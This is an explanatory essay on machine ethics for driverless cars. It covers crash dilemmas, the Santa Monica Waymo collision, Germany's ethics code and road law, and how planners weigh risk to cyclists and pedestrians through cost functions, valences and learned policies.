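# Moral judgement in driving: can it be delegated to a machine, or must human intuition stay in the loop?

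## What a driverless car has to decide, and what delegating the decision means

In a driverless car, software does all the driving within set conditions, and nobody on board has to be ready to take over. Every car on a public road puts people at some risk, and whoever drives it decides, mostly without noticing, how much of that risk each person bears. When software does the driving, people have to make that decision some other way. Philosophers, engineers and regulators disagree about whether anyone can make it in advance, and about which moral principles the software should follow.

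A driverless car is travelling down a narrow street with parked cars along one side when a child steps out from between two of them, a few metres ahead. The car can brake in its lane, or brake and steer onto the pavement. If its sensors correctly show that the pavement is empty, it should steer. But if an adult is on the pavement and braking alone will not stop the car in time, the car faces a crash dilemma, a situation in which every available manoeuvre harms someone.

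Before the child appeared on that street, the car already had to decide how fast to drive and how far to keep from the parked cars. Driving more slowly would have delayed the passenger by a few seconds. Keeping further out would have shifted a little risk from a child nobody had yet seen to an oncoming cyclist. This is an everyday risk choice, an ordinary driving decision that shifts small risks between people. Goodall (2014) argued in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that any such transfer of risk is an ethical matter, and that drivers make these decisions all the time without thinking of them as ethical, for instance when they cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room. Measurement alone can't settle how long a passenger should be delayed to avoid a small chance of hitting a child. That takes a moral judgement, just as choosing between the child and the adult does.

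Something similar happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 in the morning, a 9-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near an elementary school and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV stopped in front of it. An empty car from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was coming along the other lane at 17 mph. It braked but still hit her. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at contact below 6 mph and claims that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so if both figures hold, the car hit her with less than a fifth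 of the energy it would have had with that driver.

Neither account describes a choice between victims. The argument afterwards was about the car's initial speed of 17 mph. According to HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe*, regulators wanted to know whether that was a responsible speed among crossing guards and double-parked cars, whatever the posted limit. The limit at the spot was 25 mph, though a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet back. Braking distance increases with the square of speed. On Waymo's own figures, and assuming the same steady braking over the same stretch of road, a car that started from 15 mph would have stopped just short of the girl. This estimate is crude and ignores where she would have been by then, but a difference of 2 mph, settled before any child was visible, may have determined whether the car hit her.

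### The trolley problem and four ways of judging it

The philosophical model for the crash dilemma is the trolley problem, which Streetsblog USA's *The False 'Trolley Problem' At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025), like most accounts, credits to the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that sends it down another track, where it will kill one. Goodall notes that the problem appeals to philosophers partly because people's reactions change even when the numbers do not. Pushing a person onto the track to stop the trolley strikes people differently from throwing a switch. In the version for cars, software takes the bystander's place. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that can hit a young girl in the road or swerve into an elderly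 woman on the pavement. The Moral Machine, an online survey, gathered millions of answers on cases of this kind. The paper also gives the usual argument for taking such cases seriously, which is that a human driver acts on split-second instinct, whereas the people who build a car can set a policy for its response beforehand.

Moral philosophers mostly work with four theories of what makes an action right, and each directs attention to a different part of the street.

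Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one with the best expected outcome, counting everyone's welfare equally. A utilitarian would weigh the likelihood and severity of injuries to the child, the adult and the passenger under each manoeuvre, and choose the one with the least expected harm overall. Deontology holds that duties and rights limit what anyone may do to a person, even to achieve a better overall outcome. A deontologist would consider what the car does to the adult, who is safe unless it swerves, and might rule out swerving even though this leaves the child worse off.

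Virtue ethics holds that the right action is what a person of good character and sound practical sense would do in the circumstances. In the scene, a virtue ethicist would consider the approach as much as the crash, and ask whether a considerate driver would have been going that fast past a school. Contractualism holds that an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. A contractualist takes a rule such as "brake and stay in the lane", asks what complaint the child, the adult and the passenger could each make against it, and compares those complaints with the ones other rules would provoke.

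The ethical theory a car follows affects who gets hurt. Goodall pointed out that if a car designed to minimise the cost of damage had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would aim for the one wearing a helmet, because that rider is less likely to suffer a costly brain injury. Riders would then be at greater risk because they had protected themselves. He expected cars to need a mixture of theories, and cited radiation protection as a field that already uses one. There, a practice that exposes people has to be justified, the exposure has to be optimised, and no individual may receive more than a fixed dose.

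### Whether the dilemma ever arises

Many engineers think the literature on the trolley problem is irrelevant. David Twohig, who used to run a future-vehicles department at Waymo, argued in 2026 that journalists and philosophers discuss the problem and engineers do not, because engineers design the car so that it never faces it, as reported in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). He said the car does not react too late, as a human does. Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which develops driverless vehicles, takes the same position.

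*Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (World Economic Forum, 2018) sets out an older argument that real trolley problems are rare. A driver must see the collision coming in time to consider other paths, have exactly one other path, which also ends in a fatal collision, and be able to steer into it in time. These conditions almost never occur together, and such cases do not turn up in the news or in court. This seems right for human drivers. But the first and third conditions fail so often because people are slow, so a car that sees and reacts faster than a person will meet them more often, although the second will be as rare as before.

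Twohig's claim also describes what engineers aim for. In robotics, an "inevitable collision state" is one from which every possible movement ends in a crash. Goodall reports that researchers accept that such states can't be ruled out on a road, only made less likely. Other people move unpredictably. A driver who comes up fast behind a queue and moves into the turning lane at the last moment looks, until then, just like one about to cause a rear-end crash, and a car that took evasive action every time would itself be dangerous. Even roads without human drivers would have animals, pedestrians and cyclists, which together were involved in about 380,000 US crashes in 2000, according to counts Goodall cites.

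Events since then bear him out. In July 2026 a car in Los Angeles hit a woman who was pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Daily Dot reported that Waymo's co-chief executive, asked about a death caused by one of its cars, told an audience that the company does not say "whether" but "when". If a collision does become unavoidable, the car will do something, and even braking in a straight line is an answer to the dilemma, whether or not anybody thought of it as one. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* points out that responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for keeping a distance around the car that would prevent collisions if everyone followed them, does not cover a crash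 the car cannot avoid, yet the car will still behave in some way when one comes.

Much of the engineers' objection still holds. According to published accounts, neither the Santa Monica nor the Los Angeles crash was a dilemma. Tolmeijer and colleagues doubt that a car could always identify the people involved quickly enough to apply a rule about victims. They also report the concern that attention to crash behaviour draws effort away from ordinary traffic, where driving involves balancing mobility and efficiency against consideration for pedestrians. Roff (2018) went further in *The folly of trolleys*, arguing that many other design choices matter far more morally than trolley cases do. A car still has to make moral judgements. If dilemmas are very rare, nearly all of those judgements are about speeds, gaps and margins, which the car has to set on every trip.

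### Who is driving, and where a person can judge

How much of this falls to software depends on the vehicle. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that SAE calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support" so that people don't mistake these systems for automated ones. A good test, from the plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions*, is that anyone who is supposed to be paying attention is still driving. According to the wording reproduced in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, a Level 3 system performs the whole driving task in certain conditions but relies on a human to respond when it requests help. A Level 4 system needs no such response and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails, but it works only within a limited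 area or set of conditions. Level 5 would work wherever a human could drive.

The driverless cars now on the road are Level 4 taxis. Private buyers cannot get a Level 4 car, and Caradisiac reports that BMW and Mercedes, which launched the first Level 3 systems, have gone back to systems that the driver must supervise.

In late 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, while London is still at the testing stage (Mynet, *Robot Taksiler Nerelerde Yaygın*, 2026). Waymo operates in 15 US metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). It has kept passengers off freeways everywhere since 11 November, because California barred its cars from the state's freeways that day (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Sources disagree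 about whether Tesla also offers driverless rides. RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026) lists six cities where it does, but UA.News' *Uber announced the launch of driverless robotaxis in 2027*, citing Bloomberg, names only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox as running without an operator in the cabin.

People still exercise judgement when a car has no driver, but in fewer places. They judge when they write the standards, with time to think about questions such as how fast a car may pass a row of parked cars near a school. Up to Level 3, a person at the wheel can also judge, if there is time. Goodall cites highway design guidance that allows a driver 7 to 14 seconds to take in an unusual situation at 100 km/h and react, which is far longer than anyone would have to react to the child in the road. A person can also judge from a remote centre, usually through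 remote assistance, which means answering the car's questions or suggesting a path while the software keeps driving. In remote driving, by contrast, that person takes over the whole driving task. Finally, investigators and engineers judge when they review what happened and change the standards.

People were involved in the Santa Monica crash at every one of these points except the wheel, so no person made a judgement between the girl stepping out and the impact. Someone had decided in advance how the car should drive near a school. After the collision, a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Two federal agencies opened reviews.

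Delegation here means letting a machine make a choice in the moment under standards that people fixed beforehand. A human is in the loop only if a person must make or approve a decision, or can override it, before it takes effect. By that definition, the people who write standards and the people who review crashes are outside the loop, however much they influence what cars do. A remote agent is in the loop when the car stops and waits for an answer, but not when the car has to brake immediately.

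### Two positions

On one view, a car that applies good standards consistently is enough. A driver facing the child can do little more than react by reflex, and it would be odd to call that a moral achievement. The people who write a standard can take months over it, argue about it in public and correct it, and then every car in the fleet applies it the same way throughout a long shift. Supporters point to fleet safety records and to figures like Waymo's 6 mph for its car against 14 mph for a human driver. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because it comes from the company's own model and puts the human "in this same situation", which presumably means already doing 17 mph. It leaves out a parent who had slowed to a crawl because it was drop-off time.

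The other side has roughly that parent in mind. They think some judgements need a person in the moment, because a person notices things that matter even when nobody thought to list them. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) recalls the death of KitKat, a well-known San Francisco cat. Video shows the cat under a stationary Waymo for several seconds while a woman crouches beside the car and tries to coax it out. The car then pulls away and crushes the cat. Critics said that a human driver would easily have seen that something was wrong. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, made a similar complaint after the freeway incidents of November 2026, including one where a Waymo tried to get past police cars that were slowing the traffic on purpose. He says in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides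 on US freeways* (2026) that such a car can make sophisticated judgements about the roadway, but often "it can't understand context". Riggs still thinks the data show that the technology is safer than human drivers.

Someone who favours delegation can answer that these are gaps in the standards, which engineers can close by adding rules. They can add a rule against pulling away while a person is crouching by the wheels, for example, and the whole fleet will have it. Sometimes that works, but nobody finds a gap until it affects a person or animal, and the fix may fail. Potter reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and filed a recall report in June, after its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times, and that three of its cars drove into another closure in November.

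The two cases also differ in what a person could have done. The cat was under the car for several seconds, so if the software had alerted a remote agent, the agent would have had time to look at the woman by the wheels and keep the car where it was. In the child's case, there was no time to consult anyone.

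## What a fixed ethical framework is, in a written code and in software

An ethical framework is a set of principles, with their priorities or weights, that determines which action is right or permitted. A car that has no time to consult anyone acts on a framework that people settled earlier. People can write a framework down as a code, or build it into software that compares possible manoeuvres and picks one. Germany has a written code and a law that adopts part of it. Neither sets a numerical limit on the risk a car may impose on anyone, so engineers have to choose the numbers, and much of the moral judgement lies in that choice.

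### The German code of 2017

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission to draw up ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out 20 rules. Many concern liability, data and the handover between car and driver, and a handful directly address who gets hurt.

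Under rule 2, the state may license automated cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. Under rule 5, cars should drive defensively, look ahead and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, so that dilemmas do not arise. If harm is unavoidable, rule 7 puts human life first, and the car must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to a person. Rule 9 strictly prohibits distinguishing between victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, and it forbids people who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who have no part in them.

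In the case of the child who steps out from between parked cars while an adult stands on the pavement, rule 7 requires the car to scrape along the parked cars if that would slow it enough without hurting its passenger. Rule 9 bars it from comparing the child's age with the adult's. It also seems to bar the car from steering at the adult, who has nothing to do with the traffic. That leaves braking in the lane when scraping is not an option, even if the car then hits the child. The rules are less clear about the passenger. The commission refused to require car users to give up their lives for others, but it also held that they must not save themselves at the expense of the uninvolved. The rule leaves open whether a child who runs into the road still counts as uninvolved.

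The commission knew that rule 7 would sometimes lead to the wrong choice. Its own counterexamples are a car that hits a road tanker and causes an oil spill, and property damage that brings down a city's power grid. Either could injure far more people than the car avoided hitting. The commission adopted the rule anyway because it preferred a simple rule that engineers can build, and that works in most cases, to a subtler one that nobody could yet build. That compromise is reasonable, and anyone who writes a fixed framework will have to make a similar one at some point.

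The commission's position on whether the number of victims should count is more complicated. It started from a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this treats them as mere instruments. The commission thought a car's programming was different, because the pilot would know who was on the plane, whereas nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write the software. A program that minimises the number of people hurt could therefore be in everyone's interest beforehand, including those it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everybody's risk although the vaccine will harm a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

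The comparison holds only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally, a condition the commission itself set. A rule to hit as few people as possible probably would not do that, because it would tend to favour people who travel in groups. Someone who usually walks alone might face more risk than before. The rule could still save lives overall, but the vaccination argument would no longer justify it.

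In any case, the commission declined to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. It left one kind of case undecided, in which several people are already in immediate danger and the car can only affect how many of them die. Some members thought it reasonable to save as many as possible, but the commission could not agree and recommended further study. So the code is least definite on the question that most divides utilitarians from deontologists. (The commission also held, in rule 8, that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question.)

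### What German law took from the code

Germany changed its road traffic law in 2021 so that driverless cars could operate regularly in approved areas. The rules are in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, published as the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), which parliament last amended in May 2026. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

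- Its design must aim at avoiding and reducing damage.
- If the car can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must take their importance into account, with human life as the highest priority.
- If the car can't avoid endangering one human life or another, the system must not give any of them extra weight because of personal characteristics.

The government's bill had the same wording. Its explanatory notes, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), attribute these requirements to the ethics commission. According to the notes, the government preferred general limits within which programmers could set their parameters, because a list of particular dilemmas would always have gaps.

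Those three requirements leave out much of the code. They don't ban offsetting victims, give special protection to people who did not create the risk, or settle whether a car may consider how many people would be hurt. The commission's rule put any personal injury above property, whereas the statute gives top priority to human life and leaves the rest to the "importance" of what is at stake, so it is less clear how a car should compare a broken wrist with a wrecked lorry. These omissions may matter less than they seem to. According to the explanatory notes, any legal provision for dilemmas must respect the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and of life and physical integrity. A court could find a ban on sacrificing bystanders in those guarantees, but an engineer who reads only the statute won't find one there.

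The Act is stricter about ordinary traffic rules. If a driverless car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must stop in the safest place it can find and switch on its hazard lights. It may then propose a way forward for a human supervisor to approve, for example when a traffic light is stuck on red, as the bill's notes describe. If the supervisor instead proposes a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must not carry it out. The notes also suggest that the approved area exclude places where a car can't follow the traffic rules at all, such as some level crossings without barriers, so the framework also limits where the car may go.

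A car that obeys all of this, including any legal minimum gap for overtaking a cyclist, still has to decide how wide a gap to leave or whether to wait. The statute's aim of "avoiding and reducing damage" favours more caution but does not define how much is enough. Rule 5 of the code has the same problem. Read literally, "as little risk as possible" to vulnerable people would prevent a car from ever overtaking a cyclist.

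### How software compares manoeuvres

A conventional planning program generates many possible paths for the next few seconds, predicts what other road users will do, and chooses a path. It repeats these steps as the car moves. Moral standards can enter in two ways.

A hard constraint rules out any path that violates it, whatever the path's advantages. "Never cross a red light" and "never enter a path on which anybody's risk exceeds a set limit" are both hard constraints. A cost function scores each remaining path by adding up what engineers want the car to avoid, such as danger, harsh braking and delay. Each item has a weight, and the weights determine how much delay, for example, the car will accept to reduce danger. The car takes the path with the lowest score. A deontologist's prohibitions fit naturally into constraints and a utilitarian's comparisons into the cost function, although most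 engineers will want to use both.

The usual measure of danger is expected harm. For a manoeuvre *a*, the program takes each person *i* whom it might affect, multiplies the probability *p* of an injury by its severity *s*, and adds up the results:

H(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ(a) × sᵢ(a)

A one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury with severity 500 counts as 0.5, and so does a one-in-a-hundred chance of an injury with severity 50. If one manoeuvre could injure a person in several ways, the program adds up the values for those possible injuries too.

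*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) proposed a simple formula of this type. Goodall thought severity was its most morally difficult part, because someone has to reduce death, injury and property damage to comparable numbers. He adapted an example in which a bus veers into a driverless car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus swings back but will probably cause a severe crash with the bus.

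Suppose the bus has an 80% chance of not swinging back, and a severe crash counts as *r* times as bad as a moderate one. The expected harm is then 1 for hitting the bus and 0.8*r* for squeezing past, so the car should squeeze past only if *r* is below 1.25. Better sensors could improve the 80% estimate, but no sensor can measure *r*, so someone has to decide how much worse a severe crash is than a moderate one.

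### Passing a cyclist

The same thing happens far more often in ordinary traffic, with lower stakes each time. Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. It can pass closely, pass wide by moving partly into the oncoming lane, or wait behind. The invented numbers below show each person's expected harm, all in the same units.

| Manoeuvre | Cyclist | Passenger | Other driver | Total harm | Worst-off person's harm | Total if delay costs 6 |
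|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closely | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 (oncoming) | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Pass wide | 2 | 3 | 3 (oncoming) | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Wait behind | 1 | 1 | 1 (following) | 3 | 1 | 9 |

If only harm counts, waiting has the lowest total and is also best for whoever is worst off, so a utilitarian and someone who gives priority to the worst-off person would both choose it. But a car that gives no weight to delay would wait behind every cyclist for as long as it took, and few people would want to ride in it or drive behind it. So the engineers add a penalty for delay. If they set it at 6, the totals become 7, 8 and 9, and the close pass has the lowest. The cyclist's expected harm is then six times what it would have been if the car had waited.

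A person chose that 6. Under the total-harm rule, any figure below 4 keeps the car behind the cyclist and any figure above 4 makes it pass closely, even if the road and the sensors are the same. The engineer who picked the number may have been thinking about comfortable journey times rather than cyclists, but it still sets how much danger a cyclist should face to save a passenger some time.

The wide pass never wins on total harm, however much weight delay is given, because it is always 1 point worse than the close pass. It wins if the planner protects the worst-off person and adds delay to the harm of waiting, which gives scores of 6 for the close pass, 3 for the wide pass and 7 for waiting. It also wins on total harm if engineers add a hard constraint that no one person may bear more than 5, because this rules out the close pass and leaves the wide pass at 8 and waiting at 9. People who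 accept the same predictions and give delay the same weight can therefore still disagree about what the car should do.

### A planner with five principles

In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp describe a planner built at the Technical University of Munich that combines several of these ideas. The program generates candidate paths and predicts where other road users will go. For each path, it estimates how likely a collision with each road user is and how badly it would injure each person involved, then multiplies the two to get that person's risk.

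It then applies five principles: minimising overall risk, giving priority to the worst-off, treating people equally, taking responsibility into account, and setting a maximum acceptable risk. The maximum limits which paths are acceptable. The other four principles affect how the remaining paths compare, and their weights settle conflicts between them. Equal treatment, for instance, counts against the close pass, which gives the cyclist a risk of 6 and everyone else 0.5.

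The cyclist example shows how much depends on those weights, even in a simpler planner with only two principles. Suppose its score is the total cost, including 6 for delay, plus *w* times the worst-off person's harm. The close pass then scores 7 + 6*w*, the wide pass 8 + 3*w*, and waiting 9 + *w*. The car chooses the lowest score, so it passes closely if *w* is below one third, passes wide if *w* is between one third and one half, and waits if *w* is above one half. A company could truthfully describe any of these cars as minimising overall risk and giving priority to the worst-off.

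The Munich researchers tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and published the code. Simulation on that scale shows how a set of principles distributes risk across many ordinary situations, not just in one dilemma. But it calculates risk with a model of collisions and injuries, so errors in the model carry over into the results. It also cannot establish that the weights are right. Because the code is public, an outsider can find the weights, change them and see who would be better or worse off.

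### Ethical Valence Theory

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) use their Ethical Valence Theory, in which every road user near the car has a claim on how the car behaves. The car should satisfy as many claims as it can, in proportion to their strength. A pedestrian's claim to safety may be stronger than a passenger's because the car would injure the pedestrian more seriously. The researchers want a method that can accommodate different moral positions and produce behaviour the public would accept, and they do not try to establish which moral theory is correct.

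They add valences and profiles to the claims. A valence is an extra weight on a person's claim that reflects traits society thinks relevant, such as age group or type of road user. A profile is the rule for settling conflicts between claims. For example, a car with the profile they call "risk-averse altruist" protects the person with the highest valence in a collision, as long as this does not put its own passenger at severe risk.

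For normal driving, Evans and colleagues put the theory into a Markov decision process, a model in which the car is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state with a certain probability and receives a reward. The program looks for the actions that give the highest reward over time. The reward depends on how well the car progresses along its route, whether it obeys traffic law and whether it is getting too close to others. Any collision brings a large penalty, which in an earlier version was the same whoever the car hit. Evans and colleagues multiply this penalty, and the penalty for getting too close, by a weight that compares the other person's valence with the passengers'. As the car approaches someone with a stronger claim, the penalty for being near them increases, so the car slows down or moves away.

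In the cyclist example, suppose harm to the cyclist counts *v* times as much as harm to anyone else. With delay at 6, the close pass scores 6*v* + 1, the wide pass 2*v* + 6, and waiting *v* + 8. When *v* is 1, the car passes closely. Between 1.25 and 2 it passes wide, and above 2 it waits. This weighting directly builds in the idea that a car should take particular care around people who don't have a car body to protect them.

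If every available action leads to a collision, the program bases its choice only on harm, not progress. It estimates the harm to each person by multiplying the change in their velocity during the crash by a constant for their vulnerability. The constant depends on the type of road user and the kind of collision, and reflects the probability of a serious injury. If a pedestrian's constant were four times a passenger's, a change of 5 metres per second for the pedestrian would count twice as much as a change of 10 for the passenger. The program then weights each harm by its probability and applies the profile.

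One of the profiles is based on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities must benefit everyone, including the worst off. The car must obey traffic law even in a dilemma, and it must not endanger people who had no part in creating the situation. Evans and colleagues suggest, for example, that it should never use the pavement. Within those limits, the car minimises the largest expected harm to any one person, provided that nobody else's harm rises above a danger threshold.

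That agrees with the German code if an adult is standing on the pavement. But if the pavement is empty, a strict ban stops the car from steering onto it to avoid the child, even though this would hurt nobody. Engineers could instead ban the car from entering a pavement only when people are on it. The car would then depend on its sensors to detect everyone there within a fraction of a second, and a mistake could kill someone. The strict ban is safer if the sensors miss a person, but worse for the child if they correctly detect that the pavement is empty. Choosing between the two rules is partly an empirical question, but it also depends on whether hitting a bystander is worse than failing to avoid a child.

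Valences can also conflict with German law. Evans and colleagues list age groups and genders among the possible criteria, and one of their sample rules protects the most vulnerable road user unless this would kill a child. They insist that valences are meant to reflect relevant factors such as vulnerability, fairness and liability, not a person's popularity. German law still bars a driverless car from giving a child's life extra weight because of the child's age. A valence for cyclists looks easier to defend, since people are cyclists only while they are riding.

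The law is less clear about estimates of severity. A frail 80-year-old is likely to suffer worse injuries than a 30-year-old in the same crash, so a program that used their ages could predict the harm more accurately. It would then protect the older person more because of their age and constitution. One could call this equal concern for everyone's injuries or a forbidden distinction between people. The vulnerability constant avoids the issue because it depends only on the type of road user and the collision, but this makes the estimates cruder.

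The cyclist example suggests that a car has to trade one person's claim against another's even on an ordinary road. Each of the three people would be safest if the car waited, but the passenger also has a claim to arrive at a reasonable time, and once that counts, the car can't fully satisfy every claim. Evans and colleagues think such decisions arise mainly in risky manoeuvres and unavoidable collisions, because in normal driving a car can usually satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once. Their equations fit the cyclist example better than this description does, since the valence weights apply in all driving.

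### What "fixed" means when a car learns to drive

In the planners described so far, someone can open the program and find a number such as the 6, but this is harder when a car has learned to drive from data. Most planning software has separate layers for choosing a route, choosing a manoeuvre and controlling the car, but Evans and colleagues note that end-to-end systems are an exception. In these systems, a neural network learns to produce a path more or less directly from sensor data. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted in training, none of which alone sets the weight given to delay.

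One common way to train a network is to have it imitate recorded human driving, so how closely it passes cyclists depends on how closely the recorded drivers did. If they usually squeezed past in situations like the one in the example, the car will too, as though someone had set the cost of delay above 4, even if nobody ever considered that figure. The closest thing to a moral decision is the choice of which drivers to record and which recordings to discard. A company that removed every close pass from the data, for example, would set a standard for passing cyclists without writing a rule.

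Developers can also train a network by reinforcement, in which it drives in simulation and receives a reward for progress and a penalty for collisions or near misses. Someone has to decide how much progress is worth a given risk. But the network learns from the situations in the simulator, and if these include few cyclists, its behaviour around real ones may not reflect the reward well.

Evans and colleagues suggest a compromise that keeps the reward function in a readable form and uses machine learning only to estimate its weights from driving data. Engineers would first fit the ethical weights on specially selected dilemmas, then fit the other weights within the limits these impose. This order is meant to keep the car from learning to drive smoothly at the expense of the people it should protect. Evans and colleagues would not let the program learn the valences, because society should set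 those. The approach keeps the moral choices visible, but it works only if the whole system has a reward function that a person can read.

Engineers can put hard constraints around a network even if no one can read it. A separate program checks each path the network proposes and rejects any that would take the car through a red light or too close to a pedestrian. These constraints are a fixed standard in the ordinary sense, since someone wrote them down and they apply every time. But they only set the boundaries. If the minimum gap for cyclists is 1.5 metres, the check accepts both 1.6 metres and 2.5 metres, and the choice between them depends on what the network learned.

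Standards can also take the form of tests that a car must pass before release. A regulator could require the software to leave a certain average gap across thousands of recorded encounters with cyclists, and almost never go below a certain minimum. It would not matter which part of the network produced this behaviour. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving similarly recommended in 2017 that a neutral body keep a central catalogue of scenarios, from which it could develop general standards and acceptance tests. The Commission's rule 18 permits systems that go on learning while they drive only if they make traffic safer, meet the safety requirements for controlling the car and do not undermine the other rules.

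A learned system's behaviour can therefore be fixed between updates without anyone having chosen the standard it follows. If the company freezes the network before release, every car in the fleet will respond to the same input in the same way until the next update. But the company may never have decided how the car should treat cyclists, and the next version may treat them differently. An update intended to make the car less hesitant at junctions might also make it pass cyclists more closely, and the company will notice only if it tests for that. A company that has never measured how much room the car leaves cyclists has set no standard for it to follow, so it has not really delegated the choice but left it to whatever the data happened to contain.

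German law puts much of the burden of proof on the manufacturer, who must assess the risks and make a binding declaration that the car meets the requirements of the Act, including those on accident avoidance. The Federal Motor Transport Authority then grants an operating permit if the conditions are met. A separate ordinance on approval and operation has applied since July 2022. According to the explanatory notes published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the authority could not yet check some of the technical requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration would be enough for a transitional period.

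The authority can also ask for data once the cars are on the road. Under the Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, the owner must store information such as position, speed and sideways acceleration when certain events occur, including accidents, near misses, unplanned lane changes or swerves, and interventions by the human supervisor. Investigators can use these records to reconstruct how a car behaved in a crash dilemma. A planned pass that leaves a cyclist shaken but unhurt would probably not count as any of these events, so the law might not require a record of it, even if every car in the fleet repeatedly passed cyclists that way.

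## Moral intuition at the wheel and how far it can be trusted

A driver comes up behind a wobbling cyclist and waits because she feels, without calculating anyone's expected harm, that it would be wrong to squeeze past. That feeling is a moral intuition, a judgement that something is right or wrong, made without conscious reasoning from principles. People who want a human to keep the final say on the road usually mean something like this by "intuition", but they also use the word for reactions too fast to be judgements and for opinions they have thought about for years. Whether we lose anything by using a driverless car depends on which of these it replaces.

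### Four things people call intuition

When a child steps out from between parked cars, the driver may brake before she knows what she has seen. This reflex involves no moral judgement, since she would brake just as hard for a cardboard box. Reflexes can also go against what a driver cares about, as when someone swerves to miss a squirrel and hits a cyclist. Letting a car brake for her, sooner and harder than she would, therefore loses nothing of moral value.

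Suppose instead that the driver has a second or two, sees both the child and an adult on the pavement, and steers one way. This snap choice has moral content because she chose between people, and she may feel guilty about it for the rest of her life. It less clearly expresses her moral views, since she might have chosen differently on another day. A driverless car takes this choice away from her, but that is a loss only if people choose well under such pressure.

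Trained perception works differently. Near a school at half past eight, an experienced driver notices a car door opening and a pair of small shoes behind a parked van, and she slows down before she could explain why. Most of this is predicting that a child will appear. The moral part is treating a child she can't yet see as a reason to slow down. A self-driving car can fail to respond this way if its sensors or training data miss the cues she uses, which may be what happened with the cat under the Waymo in San Francisco. But a neural network can also learn cues from examples, as she did, without anyone listing them.

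A considered judgement is a moral judgement that a person still holds after calm reflection. It can start as an intuition, such as a driver's feeling that she passed a cyclist too closely, and it becomes considered if she thinks it over that evening and still agrees. No driver has time for this in the last second before a crash, so a driverless car doesn't replace a considered judgement at that moment, and people can build the judgements they have already made into its standards. Using a driverless car might still prevent a person from making a considered judgement about a particular case when there is time for one. For example, a car that has stopped behind a funeral procession could wait while a person decides whether going round would be disrespectful.

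### When experience makes intuition reliable

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein worked out when intuition deserves trust. They had good reason to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Klein had studied professionals who made good decisions quickly. Fire commanders, for example, usually considered only one plan, imagined how it would play out and changed it if they saw a problem.

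Kahneman and Klein give the example of nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew, but researchers took them through particular incidents and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Kahneman and Klein adopt the economist Herbert Simon's view that this kind of intuition is simply recognition, in which something in the situation matches a pattern in memory.

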